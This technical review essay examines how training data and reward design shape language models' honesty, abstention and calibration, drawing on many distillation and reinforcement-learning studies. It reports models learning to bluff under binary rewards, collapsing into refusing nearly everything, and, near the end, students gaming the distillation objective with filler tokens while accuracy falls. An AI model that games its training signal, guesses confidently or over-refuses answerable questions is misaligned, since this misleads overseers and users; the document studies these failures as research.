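The student trained on a single problem, which was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't include the initial rate. Each of the ten updates used 32 answers written by the student and moved its probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising reverse KL. Nobody supplied a correct answer or labelled the problem as unanswerable. The test had 404 unanswerable questions and 340 answerable ones, in maths, history and science.

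| Qwen3-4B | Declines unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the two sentences in its prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

With the payphone problem, the model gave about 158 more correct refusals and about 12 fewer right answers. An 8-billion-parameter model showed nearly the same pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained less from training than from having the two sentences in its prompt.

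The trained 4-billion-parameter student declined more often than its teacher on both kinds of question. Training on the mixed questions brought it close to the teacher, as distillation should. Ten updates on one unanswerable problem seem to have made it more likely than the teacher to abstain in general. Li and Gu warn that longer training raises false refusals on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge resembles missing information in the question.

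In nearly four fifths of the unanswerable cases, the original model noted in its reasoning that something was missing. It still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases, compared with 4.5% after training. A probe fitted to the original model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training (AUROC 0.957 and 0.955). The model could already detect the problem, and training made it act on it. This is an improvement in honesty in the narrow sense, since the old answers contradicted the model's own reasoning. Reasoning on unanswerable questions also became less than half as long, so shorter reasoning with fewer detours doesn't always make a model less honest.

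### Whether the teacher's prompt decides the outcome

Much of the evidence supports this. The more of the solution a teacher saw, the less doubt its student expressed. Overwriting a confidence score in the student's text and the teacher's prompt repaired much of the student's calibration. Two sentences about abstaining were enough for a student to learn to abstain. In that last case, the student had access to everything that justified the teacher's behaviour, because it could see that the payphone problem didn't give the rate. But a student that sees only a chemistry question has no justification for the certainty of a teacher that has read the solution.

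The prompt is only one influence on what the model learns. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the problem and trained with the same two-sentence instruction, the model declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than before training. The instruction worked only on a question where it changed the teacher's answer. They conclude that missing information drives the gain, but training on one of their two other answerable problems raised the share declined to 60.9%, so something else contributes too. GRPO models, which have no teacher, were about as badly calibrated as SDPO models.

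A developer can also train the student to copy the teacher only partially. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the informed teacher as the complete target, and proposes a target that carries only a set amount of the teacher's information. This could limit the certainty a student takes on, though the method is meant to improve continual learning rather than honesty.

The case closest to Schulman's argument is a teacher that has seen a fact the student lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended, with the relevant information in the teacher's prompt. The student answered 89% of questions about these disasters fully correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained with SFT. They didn't test the student on disasters that the information left out. If it had learned the teacher's readiness to answer along with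 the facts, it would give a death toll for an earthquake it had never read about instead of declining to answer.

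## Does reinforcement learning make models answer when they should abstain?

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward uses data that is about as on-policy as practical training allows. But whether the trained model still says "I don't know" when it doesn't know depends largely on how that reply is rewarded, which suggests that on-policy data alone is not enough to keep a model honest.

### The score for "I don't know"

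Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing scores higher whenever the model has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday averages 1/365 of a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade this way. A training reward with the same scoring teaches the model to guess.

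A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set λ = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score if p = 0.9 | If p = 0.6 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
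| 0 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. It recommends stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a single model can be cautious or bold as the user requires.

The calculation assumes that the model can judge p for each question and act on it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so answering and abstaining would give the same average reward at λ = 2.34.

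| Penalty | Confidence needed | Problems declined after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although it should have kept answering those. It seems to have learned one decision for all problems instead of one for each. At a penalty of 2.93, the model's accuracy had to rise by only about five points for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining, which may be why it kept answering.

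*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that answers questions using search. A reward of just 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of the time. If wrong answers earned nothing, answering would have earned more on average than refusing whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. A version trained with SFT got 53% of the questions right, so refusing everything was far from the best policy. A model trained with reinforcement learning can settle into a poor policy before it learns when to answer and when to refuse.

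### Refusals after training on maths

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how rewarding only correct answers affects refusals. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as maths problems with a missing number, or "where are all aliens located?"

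Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. On one set of unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or less after training. Even before training, the models answered most of the questions they should have refused.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table compares the two kinds of training, with accuracy averaged over five sets of answerable maths problems.

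| Model | Refuses unanswerable maths | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on answerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. In both kinds of training, the models learned from their own attempts. The two differed in the questions and in which replies earned a reward, so on-policy data alone can't explain either the loss of refusals or their return.

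The factual result is less impressive than it looks because Shi and colleagues didn't test the models on factual questions that have answers. A model that refused everything except maths problems would also have scored close to 100%. Noticing that a problem leaves out a number is also a different skill from noticing that one never learned a fact.

Training on a teacher's answers can also stop a model from abstaining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions each model left unanswered.

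| Model size | Original instruction-tuned model | After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Model trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

SFT on outside text had already removed nearly all the abstentions, so reinforcement learning had few left to remove. Accuracy on the questions that all models of a given size attempted didn't improve enough to justify the extra answers. After SFT, it fell from 12.5% to 10.5% at the smaller size and stayed at about 17.5% at the larger one, while expected calibration error rose at both. The abstention count includes any response without a recognizable answer, so some apparent abstentions may have been formatting failures.

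### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Developers have reported conflicting results for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more than the earlier o1, while DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for an explanation in the models' training. It compares 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

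| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The combination helped in all four pairs. Reinforcement learning alone was most harmful to MiMo-7B, whose TriviaQA accuracy fell from 45.4% to 15.5%. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning lowered the average of the two scores in all five pairs, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

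Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning often got stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning or gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning. These models' lower accuracy may reflect trouble producing an answer as much as a greater tendency to bluff. Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for recalling facts directly, without written reasoning, and improved their accuracy on new questions more than SFT did. The method failed on SimpleQA because the models were almost never right at the start, leaving too few correct answers to reward.

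Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached the opposite conclusion about the combined training. They compared six pairs of models on three hallucination benchmarks and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more. Four of the six reasoning models were trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's text, so their results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. But both studies tested one of the pairs, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and got opposite results.

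The benchmarks test different things. Yao and colleagues asked for short facts. Li and Ng used two sets of questions that test whether written answers are truthful, and a third that asks the model to pick the correct one of two answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) checked the separate claims in long answers against web searches.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Source |
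|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| Factual questions left unanswered | 480 | 81 | Tu and colleagues |
| Accuracy on questions both attempted | 27.5% | 34.6% | Tu and colleagues |
| ECE on those questions | 0.496 | 0.317 | Tu and colleagues |
| Supported claims in long answers | 55.0% | 44.7% | Chen and colleagues |

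R1 recalls short facts better and is better calibrated on them, but it abstains less and makes more false claims in long answers. A single hallucination rate would not show this difference. Accuracy on SimpleQA is the same whether a model declines or answers wrongly, so Yao and colleagues' gains don't rule out an increase in false statements.

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for the harm. With a reward of 1 or 0, a model that is rarely right receives an occasional large update and none the rest of the time, which makes training unstable. They also argue that the model must keep its answers varied to find the right one, and that this variety produces hallucinations. That argument fits poorly with the rising confidence that other researchers found under GRPO. Their most convincing point is that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no useful signal, because none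 of its attempts earns a reward. Similarly, rewarding abstention can't make it more common if the model never writes "I don't know".

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the data source. The SFT-only models trained on a teacher's text and the RL-only models on their own, but their training objectives also differed. The combined training used both sources and had an extra stage. The starting points also differed. One of the four successful pairs is Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so both sides have the same weights and training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, warn that labels such as "RL-only" describe a whole training recipe, not a single cause. They reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison showing that a particular change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. They consider the question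 unresolved and don't take the lack of such a comparison as evidence that reasoning training is harmless.

### Paying for abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a matched comparison in *TruthRL*, because they trained the same models on the same questions with several methods. Their binary reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Their ternary reward is the same, except that an abstention gets 0.

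They use both rewards with GRPO. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, giving two right answers, three wrong answers and three responses of "I don't know".

| Attempt | Binary reward | Compared with group average (−0.5) | Ternary reward | Compared with group average (−0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.125 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.875 |

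The binary reward discourages abstention as strongly as error. If none of the eight attempts is right, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them, so the binary reward never teaches abstention on the questions where it is most needed. The ternary reward makes abstention more likely whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold from the earlier formula.

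Wei and colleagues also tested two kinds of SFT with abstention labels. They had the model attempt each training question 256 times and labelled the question "I don't know" if every attempt failed. One version trained the model on these labels and the benchmark's reference answers. The other used rejection sampling to train the model on its own reasoning that ended in either the right answer or "I don't know". The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without search results.

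| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT, reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| SFT, reference answers and "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| SFT, own reasoning and "I don't know" | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
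| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two reinforcement learning rows are the clearest evidence that on-policy data isn't enough. Both used the model's own attempts at the same questions, but models trained with the binary reward almost never abstained, while those trained with the ternary reward abstained on about half the questions or more. Compared with the untrained Llama model, the ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by only a point. Compared with the binary reward, it lowered accuracy by 6 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

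Comparing the two SFT versions with abstention labels shows the effect of the data's source more directly. Training each model on its own reasoning preserved its accuracy but left many wrong answers. Training on reference answers produced far fewer wrong answers, mainly because the models declined to answer much more often. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the models' own text included reasoning.

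The model that learned abstention from reference answers also abstained too broadly. On school maths, it declined 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Shi and colleagues' factual test could not have detected this kind of excessive abstention.

A correctness reward doesn't always increase false statements. When Llama received search results with each question, the binary reward raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, even though the model stopped abstaining. With the ternary reward, it answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly.

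In another test, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On one set of questions, Llama declined to answer 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of them, and its accuracy was 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5%. Abstention rose gradually with the reward, without the collapse seen in *Honesty Is a Race*. The two experiments differ in model size, subject and penalty, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

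The way answers are graded also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined to answer about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a check can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

They also compared online training with DPO on a fixed collection of preference pairs. With search results, 51.1% of Llama's answers were wrong after DPO. Refreshing the pairs between rounds lowered this to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth. With the online ternary reward, 18.8% were wrong. Fresh data seems to help, but each refreshed round also added training, and the online method used a different objective.

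Figures for commercial models are much harder to connect to training data. Wei and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025, on the same four sets of questions. Based on calculations from their results, o3 got 67% right, got 33% wrong and declined fewer than 1%, while GPT-5 got 65% right, got 28% wrong and declined 7%. GPT-5 abstained somewhat more often, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell whether training data, rewards or something else caused this.

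### Accuracy, detail and relevance in long answers

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims, so grading the whole answer as right or wrong doesn't suit it. Rewarding the share of claims that are true is also flawed, because a model can raise that share by writing less or changing the subject. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

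Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0),

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a web search supports. The first part measures accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance and quality. A second language model judges the third part by comparing the answer with one from the model before this training. Adding 1 to T also gives longer answers a small advantage: one true claim out of one earns 0.5, and ten out of ten earn 0.91.

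Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers in every condition. They began with SFT on the most accurate of ten answers to each question, then continued with either DPO or GRPO. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Supported claims | Number of supported claims | Preferred to original |
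|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on own best answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| … then DPO, pairs chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| … then GRPO, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| … then GRPO, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| … then GRPO, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version that rewarded accuracy and detail scored best on the first two measures, but the judge rated its answers lowest. Rewarding accuracy and relevance instead kept most of the gain in accuracy and made the answers slightly better than the original model's. It also cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore make long answers more truthful without making them less detailed or less useful, if it rewards relevance as well as accuracy.

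Chen and colleagues credit online training for part of GRPO's advantage over DPO. But their main GRPO model was also rewarded for relevance, which wasn't used to choose the DPO pairs. Comparing DPO with GRPO rewarded for accuracy alone is fairer, and it reduces the gap in the judge's preferences from 17 points to 6. The researchers also didn't have people check the results.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with a reward for supported claims helped some models but not others. The paper's score combines the share and number of supported claims. It rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Training the models to abstain lowered the score by 23 to 37 points, because a model that declines a whole question also leaves out the parts it knows.

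Their alternative lets a model leave out only the doubtful parts. The model writes its usual reasoning, and a checker labels each step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edits the final answer to drop or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, and SFT trains the model on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer. This raised the scores of all four models by 2.6 to 10.3 points. For the two smaller Qwen models, Luo and colleagues added on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher, which raised the score by another 2.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are direct evidence that on-policy distillation can improve factual writing, although the extra stage also added 3,000 prompts and a better teacher.

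## What each kind of data does for capability

A model trained only on its own answers can improve only at tasks it already sometimes gets right. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer samples eight attempts at each problem. More than 99% of the time, all eight fail, and rejection sampling and reinforcement learning have no correct answer to learn from. SFT can learn from even a single worked solution from a teacher, so avoiding teacher data to protect a model's honesty makes such problems harder for it to learn.

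In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues distinguish expanding what a model can do from reshaping what it already does. A model can miss a useful step because it never writes the text that leads up to it, or because it writes that text but then gives the right next token almost no probability. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't identify the missing token, but on-policy distillation might. In principle, a developer could then train on the student's own text and still draw on the teacher model's knowledge.

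### Random tables and branching calculations

Most real tasks need both facts and reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show whether the student model learned new facts or got better at reasoning. Tang and Yang used artificial tasks to separate the two in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*.

Their facts are entries in random tables. Each table turns a pair of digits into another digit, and knowing one entry doesn't help predict the others. A question applies one table to two four-digit numbers, one pair of digits at a time. For example, under table 3, 1234 and 5678 give 9025. The student knows 20 of the 25 tables.

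The skill is doing a calculation in the right order. The student can already do chains such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where each step uses the previous result, but not branching calculations such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where it must return to an earlier result after working out another.

Tang and Yang made two teachers from copies of the student. One learned the five missing tables, and the other learned to do branching calculations with familiar tables. An unchanged copy served as a control. Each teacher then trained a fresh student through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The table gives averages for four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

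| Test | Control teacher | Teacher with the skill or facts | Same, right at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching calculations, unseen structures | 0.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| One-step questions about missing tables | 0.03% | 13.1% | 15.7% |

The test used branching structures that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the students', so the students had learned a general skill. They learned far fewer facts, and they scored 0.5% on seven-step chains that needed a missing table at every step.

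The scoring may overstate the failure on facts, because each answer requires four separate lookups, all correct. A student that got each digit right 58% of the time would get only 11% of four-digit answers right. One student wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135.

The same pattern appeared with real questions. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 facts that became public in 2026, after which it could answer 84.6% of the questions. Its student answered 11.3% before distillation and 9.6% afterwards. A maths teacher modestly raised its student's score on 201 competition problems, from 35 to 48, but the facts teacher's student also improved on these problems, to 39.

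### The direction of the KL

Tang and Yang also varied the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence independently, in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. Most earlier experiments lack this comparison.

For facts, only the direction of the KL divergence mattered. On text written by the student, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the missing tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen and from 33% to 94% for Gemma. Forward KL on the teacher's text gave almost identical results, 54% and 93%.

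Students generally learned the skill better from their own text than from the teacher's. Tang and Yang measured how probable each student found correct solutions to unseen branching problems. Training Qwen on its own text instead of the teacher's raised the typical probability of a whole solution from 19% to 29% with reverse KL, and from 23% to 45% with forward KL. Gemma also did better with its own text. The test scored solutions in the teacher's format, which should favour training on the teacher's text, so the advantage for the student's text is convincing. Accuracy was also higher with the student's text in three of the four comparisons.

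Tang and Yang's explanation is that reverse KL hardly penalizes a student for leaving out an answer it considers unlikely. But a student that spreads its probability over wrong answers does incur a large penalty. What shrinks is the push towards the right answer. For an answer a, with student probability p(a) and teacher probability t(a), one training step changes the answer's score in proportion to

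reverse KL: p(a) × [KL − ln(p(a)/t(a))],

forward KL: t(a) − p(a),

where KL is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.991 and every other digit 0.001, while the student divides the rest of its probability evenly.

| Student's probability for the right digit | Reverse KL | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
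| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 4.70 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A student model that doesn't know which of ten digits is correct still gives the right one a reasonable probability, so reverse KL can teach it something. It might initially give an unfamiliar person's name a probability of one in a million. This difference could explain why the students learned some table entries but none of the news from 2026. The simplest form of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens the student samples, so it provides no direct training signal for answers the student never samples.

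Slow training may also have contributed, because the distillation runs used a learning rate about 33 times lower than the one used to teach the teachers their facts. Tang and Yang used one random seed, trained only small sets of added weights, and didn't try forward KL on the 2026 facts.

Other objectives gave mixed results with Qwen3-4B. ToDi, which blends the two directions separately for each token, did best on both tests, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on branching calculations. An equal-weight Jensen–Shannon divergence scored only 9.1% on facts.

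### Learning about recent events

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that a model can learn new facts on-policy. When they taught a model about natural disasters of 2025, their informed self-distillation beat SFT on direct questions. It did even better on indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year, answering 98% correctly compared with 80% for SFT. The original model answered none correctly, and continuing its pre-training on the articles raised its score on the indirect questions to only 7%.

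The two studies' results are consistent if Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL, which they say worked best in practice. But their appendix gives a reverse KL gradient as the one used in all the main experiments, so this explanation is uncertain. They also gave the teacher both the article and a worked answer, and the student's score on direct questions fell from 89% to 75% when they gave the teacher only the article. Finally, they updated all the model's weights, whereas Tang and Yang updated a small added set.

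A developer can also take facts from documents and behaviour from the model itself. At Thinking Machines, Lu started from Qwen3-8B to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Lu trained one version on the documents alone and another on a mix that included 30% ordinary chat, with answers written by Qwen3-8B. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher in on-policy distillation, with chat prompts unrelated to the company.

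| | Questions about the company | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| … then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last stage contained no company facts, yet knowledge scores rose by five points. The model had presumably stored those facts already and become better at using them. Dang and colleagues similarly found that a little training on known facts restored answers that seemed lost. Training on chat answers from the model itself preserved its behaviour better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Lu didn't measure whether the assistant made things up about documents it hadn't read.

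### When the student can't learn the answer

Gekhman and colleagues found that a model makes more errors as it learns unfamiliar facts. A method that barely teaches such facts might therefore benefit honesty, but it would leave the model's knowledge out of date. Forward KL teaches more facts but trains most strongly on the ones the student knows least, so it could cause those errors even when the student generates the text.

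Reverse KL isn't safe in every case, though. The Han Solo question from Schulman's talk shows why. As before, the student gives the right title a probability of 0.02, "I don't know" 0.30, and wrong titles 0.68. Two invented teachers both give the right title 0.98, but differ in what they do with the remaining 0.02. The formula for reverse KL gives these pushes:

| | Right title | "I don't know" | Wrong titles |
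|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's probabilities | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Push on the student | +0.15 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Teacher B's probabilities | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Push on the student | +0.16 | −0.49 | +0.33 |

The student learns little about the correct title from either teacher. Teacher A makes the student more likely to answer "I don't know". Teacher B almost never gives that answer, and its student learns to replace "I don't know" with wrong titles. A strong teacher that can answer the question would seldom need to say "I don't know", so it may well resemble teacher B.

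This is an inference from the mathematics. Tang and Yang measured recall and reasoning, but not how often their students declined to answer or lost facts they had known. Repeating their test on 2026 facts with a student that sometimes declines to answer would largely show whether the inference is correct.

### Cost and accuracy

Once a good teacher exists, on-policy distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers put their largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. They distilled the smaller models from larger ones instead, which took a tenth of the GPU hours, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Thinking Machines reproduces the report's comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as ways to continue after off-policy distillation. The comparison includes scores on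 GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Training | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| … then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation used less compute and produced a more accurate model. But both methods built on an earlier stage of training on teacher data, and the compute saving assumes that a trained teacher already exists.

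Lu's own experiment had the same structure. SFT on 400,000 solutions from a stronger model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Lu estimates that reaching 70% with SFT alone would have required about two million solutions. By that estimate, SFT would take 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the solutions already exist, and 30 times as much if the stronger model has to generate them. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

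Shenfeld and colleagues report the opposite ranking. Their on-policy method needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes four times as long. They compare the resources needed to train on a given dataset, while Lu compares the resources needed to reach a given score, at a point where extra SFT data helps very little.

Training on the student's own text takes more resources but can improve accuracy. On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried training the student on text written by the same informed teacher. This beat SFT on the original demonstrations but did worse than training on the student's own text. On science questions, their method's advantage over SFT grew with model size. It scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points above it with 7 billion parameters, and seven points above it with 14 billion. A small model benefits less from the demonstration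 in its prompt, so it makes a poor teacher.

### How much the teacher contributes

Some of the gain from on-policy distillation may have little to do with the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) checked whether teachers' signals agreed with the correctness of a student's final answers to maths problems. The signals disagreed 30.6% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% for a 235-billion-parameter teacher, because the larger teacher marked down nearly every answer, right or wrong.

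This is partly expected, because a wrong answer that follows from the steps before it should look likely to the teacher, as in Lu's frying-pan example. But the student improved about equally whether Ding and Zhang trained it on all its attempts, only those with misleading signals, or only those without.

They then removed the teacher. A fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens that the student had found least likely worked about as well as distillation. Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain worked better still. These are Qwen3-1.7B's average scores on three maths competitions, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off except in the last row:

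| | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| On-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Penalty on unlikely tokens, no teacher | 35.8% |
| Before training, reasoning mode on | 35.2% |

The last row suggests that the penalty got the model to reason at length, which it could already do when asked. Its answers grew longer and contained more words such as "wait" and "but". When Ding and Zhang left out the points where such words were among the likely options, most of the gain disappeared.

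A penalty on unlikely tokens can't explain Tang and Yang's result. Before distillation, their Qwen3-4B student solved only 1.5% of one set of branching problems, even with 32 attempts at each, so the penalty would have discouraged the rare right step along with the wrong ones. The teacher seems to matter much more when the skill is new to the student than when the student only needs to use an existing skill more reliably.

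*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that distillation in maths mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The distilled models beat the original when each had a few dozen attempts per problem, but the original caught up as the number of attempts rose towards 1,024. In one comparison of four teachers, the strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, produced the worst results, and its 1.7-billion-parameter student stayed near 2% on the AIME 2025 competition. The best results came from a GRPO-trained teacher the same size as the student.

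To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured how much more a teacher favoured the student's right answers than its wrong ones. The strongest teacher favoured the wrong answers more, so training steered the student towards its own mistakes.

They also found that students could exploit the objective, which averages the teacher's signal over an answer. Suppose 100 tokens of bad reasoning have an average signal of −0.3. Adding 900 filler tokens with a signal of zero improves the average to −0.03 without fixing the reasoning. Other students wrote a safe opening and stopped. In both cases the average signal improved while accuracy fell, so a developer who watches only the distillation loss would miss the problem.

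Mixing a little of the teacher's text into the student's own can help with problems the student rarely solves. *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the student propose each token and sometimes replaced it with one the teacher favoured more. The text then followed a blend of the two models, while the loss function stayed the same. Across six small students, average accuracy on maths was 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. When the students had 16 attempts at each problem, the largest gains came on problems they had solved at most three times in 16 before training. The gains are small, but they support the basic case for outside text, which is that it shows the student text it wouldn't produce alone.

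### Reinforcement learning on old attempts

In reinforcement learning, training on attempts by an older copy of the model seems to cost little. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a method called OAPL for attempts that are many updates out of date. It gives every attempt a target:

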